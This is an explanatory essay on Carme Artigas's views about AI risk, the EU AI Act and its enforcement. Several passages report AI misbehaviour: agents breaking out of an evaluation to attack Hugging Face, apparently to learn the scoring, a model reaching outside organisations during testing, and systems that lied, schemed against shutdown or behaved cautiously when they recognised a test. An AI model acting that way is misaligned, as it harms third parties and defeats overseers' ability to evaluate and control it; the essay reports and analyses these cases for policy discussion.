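# Carme Artigas on frontier AI risks and international coordination after the EU AI Act

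## Who Carme Artigas is and where her views are recorded

Carme Artigas is a Spanish technology entrepreneur and former government official. From January 2020 to December 2023 she was Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, a post one rank below minister. In her last month there she led the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act on behalf of the member governments. From October 2023 she also co-chaired the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres set up to advise him. Since then she has spoken and written about the dangers of the most capable AI models, enforcing Europe's rules on them, and how far countries need to coordinate.

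Most of her statements on these matters are short, spoken remarks made to very different audiences over nearly three years. She often draws on both the law she negotiated and the UN group she chaired in the same answer, so it helps to know about them.

### From the data business to government

Artigas came to regulation from industry. She trained as a chemical engineer in Barcelona, and Santander's *Carme Artigas*, a biography on the bank's website, lists early jobs at Procter & Gamble and as director of business incubators for Barcelona's city council. Between 1999 and 2003 she ran Ericsson Innova, the telecoms company's European investment fund, and was responsible for nine unlisted technology companies, according to Nazca (2026), the private equity firm she has since joined. In 2006 she co-founded Synergic Partners, an early European company in big data, the analysis of very large datasets.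 Telefónica bought it at the end of 2015. Euroamerica's *Carme Artigas* (2021) says she stayed on as chief executive until the end of 2018, then advised company boards until the government appointed her.

Much of her work as Secretary of State was promotion and spending. Her office produced a national AI strategy, a digital skills plan and a Charter of Digital Rights, and she worked on a law to help start-ups. It also managed almost 30% of Spain's EU recovery money, according to a CV from the Ministerio de Educación, Formación Profesional y Deportes.

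Her biographies disagree on some details, including her birth year and degree. The Belfer Center's *Carme Artigas*, from the Harvard research centre where she is a senior fellow, lists her birth year as 1971, her degree as telecommunications engineering, and her appointment as "UN Commissioner" on AI as 2022, a year before the UN advisory body existed. A speaker's biography, also titled *Carme Artigas*, gives 1968 as her birth year, and the Santander and Nazca biographies both give her degree as chemical engineering. The Belfer page is good evidence only for her fellowship.

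### The AI Act and the deal of December 2023

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024) describes it as the first binding law of its kind and explains that it grades AI systems by risk. Most systems carry no obligations. High-risk ones must meet requirements such as those on risk mitigation and data quality. A few uses are banned, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament, list the better functioning of the EU's internal market among the Act's aims, alongside limiting risks and supporting innovation. Artigas tends to defend the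 Act on both grounds at once.

A general-purpose AI model is hard to regulate under a law that grades AI by its use, because it can perform many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples. The same model may write a birthday poem, rank job applicants and help someone find a security flaw in a bank's software, so it has no single use to grade. The European Commission had drafted its proposal around uses in 2021, before ChatGPT. The Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, but the governments had not yet agreed how far to follow the Parliament.

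The difficulty was deciding who should bear the duties. If they fall only on the company that puts a product on the market, a small firm selling a recruitment tool has to answer for a model it did not train and cannot inspect. If they fall on the developer, they also fall on the few European companies trying to catch up with American ones. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had its own developer, Mistral, to consider, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the Union's population can block an EU law, so these three, which together passed the population threshold, needed one more government to join them.

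Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member governments sit, so Artigas spoke for all 27 of them, including the three that had objected a few weeks before the last round of talks. She negotiated with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who represented the Parliament, and the Commission was the third party. The last round opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after more than thirty hours of talks. The deal kept binding rules but split them into tiers, with lighter duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models. Spain had been circulating tiered drafts since the autumn, so on this issue Artigas defended a middle course, in which legal duties grew with the power of the model. The other long dispute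 was over police use of facial recognition, where she argued for the exceptions to a ban that the governments wanted.

A presidency negotiator works to a mandate, so Artigas's later remarks are better evidence of her own views than the deal is. In a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024), she called herself "an active negotiator" on the Act and presented it as Europe's solution, one that need not suit everyone. She also said that the industry had helped to design much of it and that it contained mechanisms for its own renewal. Two months later, at a business conference run by Fortune, she said the Act would create certainty in the market and trust among consumers, and she cited its provisions for supervised testing as proof that it was not against innovation. That same month, she told start-up founders that the idea of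 the Act killing innovation was an "absolute lie".

Her biographies simplify this history. Santander calls her the "lead negotiator" who secured the Act's approval, while Science|Business says more precisely that she led the negotiations in the Council. The December deal was also a political agreement, not yet a law. Officials finished the text, and the Parliament and Council adopted it, in the first half of 2024, after she had left office.

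"Frontier model" is a looser term than any of these. In policy debate it means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is not a term in the AI Act, where the nearest equivalent is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. The two categories can differ because a model can still meet the legal criteria after better models have overtaken it. Artigas uses "frontier model" in the policy sense, not as a legal category.

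### The UN advisory body

Guterres announced the UN advisory body in October 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and for two months Artigas did both jobs. She said at the Fortune conference that Guterres wanted to know whether the world needed any global governance of AI beyond companies' own guidelines and national or regional laws. The body's interim report of December 2023 covered why AI needs governing and what to govern, as Artigas explained in a speech reported in the trade outlet Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024). The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 and proposed institutions, including a scientific panel.

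The body had 39 members, including Artigas, from universities, companies, governments and civil society in rich and poor countries. Her co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Artigas told Amanpour and Company that more than 2,000 experts took part in over 70 consultations. A group this mixed can publish only what all its members will sign, so its reports are a poor guide to any one member's views, including Artigas's. The same is true of "What Global AI Governance Must Do", an article of 21 December 2023 that Project Syndicate's *Carme Artigas* page lists under her name with co-authors.

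The members sat as independent experts and could only make recommendations. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, the governments' own text, which took up some of the report's proposals. Two days before the vote, Artigas still allowed that governments might not take up all of them. South Summit's *Carme Artigas*, a conference biography, overstates the outcome by saying that the General Assembly adopted the report itself.

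### What she does now

Artigas has been a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center since October 2023 and works there on AI and geopolitics. South Summit also lists her as a fellow in AI ethics at ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

On 7 September 2026 Nazca, a Spanish private equity firm, announced Artigas as an operating partner. She chairs its new Technology Committee and helps to find, assess and monitor investments in young companies with disruptive technology. The firm wants her above all for "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and for its activities in aerospace, security and defence.

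One week later Artigas (2026), in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, accused the AI industry of knowing its own risks for years and avoiding supervision for just as long. The timing raises the question of a conflict of interest. Nazca's announcement mentions no stake in any developer of frontier models, but a firm that backs European technology gains if investors and governments grow warier of depending on American suppliers. Still, she held similar views before she had the job. In November 2024 she was already telling founders that the United States promoted the story of European over-regulation to scare off investment and make European start-ups cheaper to buy. Her appointment is a reason to read her more carefully on European autonomy and defence than on topics such as disinformation. On defence, the appointment is in some tension with her UN work, because in September 2024 she said that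 her group was calling for a treaty in 2026 to ban autonomous weapons.

### The record of her statements

The clearest early evidence of how Artigas ranked the risks is UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI*, an interview from 28 December 2023, her last day in office. It was published as questions and answers, and the interviewer asked her directly whether the experts who wanted a pause in AI research were right.

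The two longest records come from the autumn of 2024. Amanpour and Company, a programme on the American public broadcaster PBS, published a full transcript of her conversation with the journalist Hari Sreenivasan, with a few inaudible gaps. The Fortune session, titled "The Governance of AI" (Fortune, 2024), paired her with Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute. Its transcript is also complete but appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software. It gives Artigas's name as "Karma" and "Kadma", and calls the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, the "ICC panel". In both conversations she was speaking unscripted in her second or third language, so her general position is more reliable than details such as numbers. For example, she told PBS that the AI Act forbids five uses of AI, but the 2024 text lists eight.

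Press reports can also mislead by quoting Artigas selectively, as coverage of the Fortune session shows. In the transcript, she explains why AI needs coordination across the whole UN system. The problem, she says, is "not only affecting the safety in the frontier models of the future" but also human rights in the present. *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international...* (Burleigh, 2024) kept only the second half of that sentence and attached it to a point about inequality between countries. Anyone who read only the article would conclude that she had not mentioned frontier models. Newsbook and Science|Business also mix quotation with paraphrase, and there is no transcript to check them against.

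There is almost no record of Artigas's views from 2025, so they can only be inferred from what she said before and after. DES's *Carme Artigas* lists her as a speaker at a technology fair in Málaga that June, but the listing does not record her views. She returned to the fair in June 2026 to talk about the geopolitics of AI, according to a press release from DES (2026).

*La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic que hi ha últimament amb la IA* (Frisach, 2026) describes the events that preceded Artigas's statements of September 2026. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI would end humanity at 10%, and the industry was still reacting to the news that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Artigas responded twice on 14 September, on Catalan television and in the opinion piece. The piece's title plays on a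 Spanish idiom, to have fallen out of a cherry tree, for someone who pretends to have only just noticed the obvious. In October she gave a calmer interview to Esteban García at the Foro La Toja, a conference in Galicia, published as *Carme Artigas* (García, 2026). Its headline quotes her on the freedom to form one's own opinion, which she considers the great right that AI threatens.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record |
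|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | Article for Project Syndicate | Joint text with co-authors |
| 28 December 2023 | Interview with UN News | Questions and answers |
| Early September 2024 | Speech in Santander, in Spanish | Press report by Newsbook |
| 20 September 2024 | PBS interview | Full transcript from Amanpour and Company |
| 11 November 2024 | Fortune Global Forum, New York | Full transcript from Fortune; short press report by Burleigh |
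| Late November 2024 | Europe Startup Nations Alliance forum | Press report by Science Business |
| June 2026 | Technology fair in Málaga | Press release by DES |
| 14 September 2026 | Opinion piece in elDiario.es, in Spanish | Her own text |
| 14 September 2026 | *Cafè d'idees*, RTVE, in Catalan | Television interview, with an article by Frisach |
| 17 October 2026 (publication) | Foro La Toja, in Spanish | Interview by Esteban García |

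## Which AI risks she puts first

Artigas worries most about AI's effect on people's judgement. When she ranks the risks, or comes close to ranking them, she puts fabricated text and images, manipulation, and machines that pass for people ahead of systems that escape human control. She accepts that advanced models may become unsafe, but in 2024 she described that as a long-term risk.

### The December 2023 interview

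Artigas told UN News that it was "a little bit naive to ask for a pause in innovation". She wanted research to speed up so that people could find solutions. She then brought up extinction herself, saying that "the real existential risk is that we all become mad", because we can no longer believe what we see, hear or read. She did not see the risk as "an Armageddon created by robots that kills us all".

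Both answers address weaker positions than the other side held. The best-known call for a pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to make existing systems safer. Jaan Tallinn, who sat on the UN advisory body with Artigas, co-founded the institute and signed the letter. Artigas's case for more research is a good answer to someone who wants to halt all of it, but a weaker answer to the letter, because faster progress on capabilities leaves less time to find the solutions she was hoping for.

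Researchers who fear losing control of AI have in mind a very capable system, not necessarily a robot, that pursues an aim its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop or correct. Artigas seems to have chosen the phrase "existential risk" for its force. Philosophers use it more narrowly than she did, for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so mass confusion would qualify only if people could never recover from it.

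Earlier in the same interview she had said that this wave of AI was different because the technology "can continue evolving without human agency". Her next remarks were about trust and a world in which nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote something, even though the quoted claim sounds like the first step of the argument she went on to dismiss. The two claims fit together if she meant that people lose their sense of what is real as AI produces more of what they see, with less human intention behind it.

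Artigas gave no reason why a technology that develops without human direction should damage only our beliefs. Her remark was closer to a forecast than a description, because in 2023 engineers still chose the training data and decided what to release. If the forecast comes true, it will support the people she disagreed with at least as much as it supports her.

### Values now, safety later

By the summer of 2024, Artigas was criticizing other governments over which AI risks they put first. In an article for *Reglamento Europeo de IA* (2024), a special issue of Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital on the AI Act, she wrote that the rest of the world had reacted to Europe's plans by concentrating on long-term existential risks and forgetting present ones. The present risks she listed were disinformation, discrimination, manipulation, surveillance and deepfakes. Her examples of this reaction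 were the G7's code of conduct for generative AI, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit. She called all three valuable but insufficient.

The criticism is only partly fair. It fits the Bletchley summit, which focused mainly on the most advanced models, but Biden's order had whole sections on civil rights, privacy and workers. Artigas was also arguing that a law she had just negotiated was original. That law has its own rules for models that pose systemic risk, so it covers the larger dangers more fully than her article did.

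She was more even-handed that September on Amanpour and Company, where she said AI threatens fundamental values in the short term and safety in the long term. She said countries could compete for market share and talent but not on safety, and that everyone had to get things right the first time because the harm might be irreversible. She also felt that people were focusing on the risks and neglecting the opportunities. She was there to present the UN advisory body's report, so some of this balance may reflect the group's views.

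She sorts risks by both date and kind, and the two do not always match. Mass-casualty misuse, for example, has no obvious place in her scheme. Using a model to help make a biological weapon is a safety problem, but it requires only a capable model and a person who wants to kill, not a future machine with aims of its own. A long-term risk can also arrive early, as one did less than two years after the interview.

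### The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The public alarm came in September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Frisach, the heads of several AI companies were by then asking to "stop the machines", and the newspaper *Ara* had reported that OpenAI was postponing its stock-market listing because of the dangers. In *De què tenen por els treballadors d'IA que renuncien*, Noguera Martínez (2026) described what former employees feared from ever more powerful models. Sisteré Saureu (2026) reported in *Claus del debat sobre la IA* that Donald Trump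 opposed slowing down because he thought it would give China an advantage. Artigas's 2023 remark about naivety is hard to apply to this debate because she was answering a question about outside experts, and now some of the people building the technology wanted to stop.

She discussed the alarm with Gemma Nierga on *Cafè d'idees* on 14 September. Frisach's introduction says Artigas explains the reasons for the panic and the most dangerous risk in uncontrolled AI development, but he doesn't name that risk in his headline or summary. Neither is evidence that she now ranked loss of control higher, or that she thought someone had manufactured the panic.

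In the opinion piece she published that evening, Artigas accuses the industry of having known its own risks for years, which assumes that the risks are real. Other Spanish critics of the industry were more sceptical. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, three academics described talk of extinction as a smokescreen for immediate problems, but they took the recent attacks seriously and wanted them treated as cybercrimes, with developers legally liable.

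In October, Artigas spoke to Esteban García about the freedom to form one's own opinion. She was making a claim about rights, which does not show how she would weigh that freedom against a risk to millions of lives. The claim does go further than what she said in 2023, when she feared that people would be unable to trust the evidence in front of them. Someone with accurate information can still leave the thinking to a persuasive machine.

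Her remarks at a conference in Oleiros, Galicia, that May suggest similar priorities. According to OECD's *UN AI Advisor Warns of Risks* (2026), she singled out two dangers: technology that simulates human beings, and the sale of neural data (recordings of brain or nerve activity). The OECD used AI to write this summary of press coverage, so it can be relied on for the subjects she raised but not for her wording. Both dangers concern the individual's mind. A machine that seems human can win someone's trust, and a company with neural data may learn things people never chose to reveal.

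Her emphasis has changed more than her view. She had joked about robots, but in 2024 she acknowledged long-term safety risks, and her attention has moved from false information to independent thought. But she still put human judgement at the centre in the October interview and the Oleiros talk, one before the Hugging Face attack and one after, as she had in 2023. She also draws limits on the same principle. In the 2024 article she praised the AI Act for ruling out some uses of AI even where they are technically possible, and in October 2026 she said that not everything technically possible should be done.

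### What experts told the UN advisory body

The best early support for her ranking is a survey in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which she co-chaired. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the survey from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts in 68 countries responded. They rated their concern that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months", scoring each of 14 types of harm from one ("not concerned") to five ("very concerned"). The table gives the share who chose four or five.

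| Type of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
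| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% |
| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

The first six figures come from the report's text. The other eight are sums of rounded percentages in its chart, so they may be off by a percentage point.

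The experts were judging what would get noticeably worse by about November 2025, not which risk was worst. Their ranking looks almost exactly like hers, with damage to information at the top and loss of control next to last, but someone who thought loss of control the gravest danger of the century could still have given it a low score for those 18 months. The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after the period ended. The list also had no separate entry for mass death, which respondents would have had to consider under terrorism or war.

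The organisers invited people from the networks of the envoy's office and the advisory body, then added people whom the first respondents recommended. About three-quarters of respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, and a little over a third in training or developing AI. They were relevant people to ask, but many moved in the same circles as Artigas, so their agreement with her is not fully independent. They also did not share her lack of interest in misuse, placing terrorism and crime only six points below disinformation.

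### The case for putting catastrophe first

A survey with a longer horizon produced different results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks by probability and severity over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of the group. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if present trends continue. That threshold does little to rank the risks because so many passed it. The severity ratings are more useful, with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons among the five risks from which the experts expected the worst harm.

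Artigas's order is weakest on severity, as her own remarks on irreversible harm show. A society that has been deceived can correct the record, rebuild its newspapers and teach people to check what they read, though it may do so slowly and badly. Nobody can reverse a pandemic that has killed millions, or easily take back control from a system that resists correction. If we have to get things right the first time because we may not be able to undo the damage, that applies most strongly to these two cases.

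Even a small probability then matters a great deal. Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will end humanity is one person's guess, but even a chance a hundred times smaller, 0.1%, of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows how to measure such a probability, and that multiplying a guess by a huge number gives the guess too much influence. These objections are reasons to distrust the total, but they don't show that the risk is small.

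The evidence has also grown since 2023. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In a preliminary report released on 1 July, the UN scientific panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the panel described laboratory cases of systems that lied and schemed to avoid being shut down, as well as models that recognise a test and behave more cautiously until it is over. The panel's data ran only to May, according to a speaker quoted in the UN transcript of the launch, so it could not take account of the attack on Hugging Face.

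The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, is more cautious but still uncomfortable for Artigas. As quoted by Computer Weekly, it finds an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It is also unclear whether today's safeguards will work on more capable systems. Neither finding proves that a catastrophe is likely, but they do mean that a government that waits for clear proof may not get it until a catastrophe happens. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

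### The case for her order

The best defence of Artigas's priorities starts with the fact that deepfakes and automated propaganda already exist, whereas the worst outcomes of losing control of AI are still hypothetical. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that experts in the Delphi study also counted information among the sectors most vulnerable to AI, along with finance and national security.

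The more interesting part of the defence is that every other protection depends on shared knowledge. Suppose an AI system cuts off a country's electricity. The engineers publish what they found, but half the population thinks the report is fake and blames a foreign government. Parliament will then struggle to agree on rules to prevent a second blackout. People who want to prevent catastrophes are counting on societies to learn from warnings, which a society cannot do if it cannot establish what happened.

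This is a strong argument for protecting public knowledge early, but it doesn't show that confusion is the greater harm, because it relies largely on the disasters that confusion would leave us unable to prevent. It also covers only some of the defences, since a developer can secure its computers or refuse to release a dangerous model whatever the public believes. The safety report found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are, so the claim that we are all going mad also needs better evidence.

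Artigas's worries about trust overlap with worries about controlling advanced AI when models are tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, its evaluator cannot believe what she sees, and in 2023 Artigas feared something very close to this for everyone. Her concern with trust is therefore a good reason to care about control, though she has usually treated them as separate problems. Her order is a fairly good guide to which harms need attention soonest, but a much less convincing guide to which would be worst. Governments that prepare only for the most urgent harms may have no time left to prepare for the worst ones.

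## Enforcing Europe's rules on the most capable models

Artigas wants binding rules, and somebody to enforce them, for both deepfakes and unsafe models. Her argument can now be compared with a law in force, because the AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### Her case for binding rules

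On Amanpour and Company in September 2024, Hari Sreenivasan told Carme Artigas that American regulation runs five to eight years behind the technology. Artigas agreed that this was the big challenge and said that a law has to include a way to keep it up to date. She also refused "to wait until the harm is done", and said that nobody needed five more years to know the potential risks. She made a similar argument about emergencies in her Santander speech that month, as reported by Newsbook. She said the world had no way to settle who was responsible for an AI incident or to coordinate a global response, and she wanted both in place before an incident happened.

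The two claims depend on each other. Legislators who act before harm occurs have to write rules for technology they have not seen, and such rules quickly become outdated. The AI Act provides some ways to update its rules. For example, the Commission can change the threshold for the most powerful models through a short procedure in which the Parliament and the governments can only object. But the first large revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026, went through the full legislative process and mainly postponed obligations, which shows that revision can weaken a law as well as update it.

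In October 2026 she answered another objection, that Europe cannot regulate technology companies it relies on. "We depend on the energy companies and we also regulate them," she told Esteban García. The comparison shows that dependence doesn't rule out regulation, but an electricity company cannot easily leave, because its power stations, cables and customers are in the country that regulates it. A developer in California can release a model late in Europe or not at all, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some versions of its Llama models and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

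Imported gas is a closer comparison. The Commission imposed binding conditions on the Russian supplier Gazprom in 2018, and in 2022 Gazprom cut off several member states for other reasons. Artigas seems aware of the weakness, because in the same interview she wanted the EU to decide which parts of the AI supply chain it should control, especially energy and industrial data. If the EU controlled something developers need, it would be harder for them to stop supplying Europe.

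### Her changing judgement of the industry

In 2024, Artigas told Sreenivasan, "I would say that companies are very, very responsible," and added that they needed to do things better and improve their products. Two years later, in her elDiario.es piece, she accused the same industry of having known its risks and avoided supervision for years. If that accusation is right, the industry was already avoiding supervision when she called it responsible.

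The setting explains some of the difference. Sreenivasan had asked her about biased image recognition, not dangerous models, and she was promoting a UN plan that needed companies to take part. Even then, she did not trust companies to police themselves. In Santander she said that it was fine for them to have ethics guides, but that governance supplies the mechanisms for applying them. She has since become much more critical of the companies' motives, though she still proposes nearly the same remedy.

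The first half of her accusation is easy to support. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The second half is true of some companies some of the time. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked American senators to license powerful models. But in June, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

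OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. The charge of "avoiding supervision" fits Meta's choice better than Anthropic's. Accusing the whole industry obscures that difference, which a regulator would want to know when deciding which company to inspect first.

### Which models the rules cover

Artigas is not known to have commented on the AI Office, the code of practice or the Omnibus. The law is much more specific than her arguments for it.

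The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, to train it. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

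6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the line.

The number of operations measures how much computation went into training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. Counting operations is useful because the developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training. Its developer must notify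 the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, so notice can arrive before training ends.

All developers of general-purpose models have duties such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. Article 55 of the Act adds four more for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

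The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns these short instructions into procedures. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that non-signatories have to meet the same expectations by other means. Harmful manipulation is close to Artigas's main worry. The code does not rank manipulation and loss of control, whereas she usually has.

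### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, starts by demanding documents and information. If these are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can then order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

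So far the Commission's language has been stronger than its actions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could even recall models. A month later the EU still insisted that the threat of huge fines or bans made the Act powerful enough, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026).

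The office has sent only questions so far. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra ones on Article 55 for models with systemic risk, as Mätzler describes. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

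By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

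Four months of questions are not a failure, because a hasty fine that a court annulled would damage the office more than a slow start would. But the office asked about these incidents only after they happened, which Artigas wanted governments to avoid.

### Models still in testing

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act has no approval stage at which the Commission would routinely do so.

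Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) set out both sides of the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly excludes testing and that it "never envisaged" agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the office would not police the testing phase, but said that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face did affect customers in the EU.

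The Act's text mostly favours Scannell. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent loose on the internet does not seem to fit that definition, because nobody intended Hugging Face to be part of the trial. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for somebody to have authority over escapes, but it doesn't show that this law gives the AI Office that authority.

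The Commission has a better argument if it starts from the companies' duty to assess risk. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies signed the code of practice, which asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. A cautious company might do that without conceding that it had to, but the notification makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the Act was irrelevant. OpenAI would have another defence, since the attack took place in July, before the power to fine began in August.

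If the lawyers are right, Artigas's argument supports a stronger law than the one she negotiated. A law that applies only once a model is released doesn't cover damage the model could do during testing. Starting the duties with training, or with a company's first internal use of a model, would close that gap. It would also give officials access to unfinished research, which a company training its models in the United States might refuse to grant.

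### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendments dealt mainly with other parts of the Act. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
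| Duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. De la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, points out that new transparency duties began in August while protection against AI tools in employment and migration was postponed. This order is odd given Artigas's ranking of the risks. In 2024 she accused other governments of forgetting present harms such as discrimination, yet job applicants rejected by biased systems must now wait sixteen more months for those safeguards.

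The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision beyond models. The office now supervises many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model and sells, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement and border control. A company with a product in every member state can deal with one regulator instead of 27, but the AI Office was already short of staff.

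### Staff and costs

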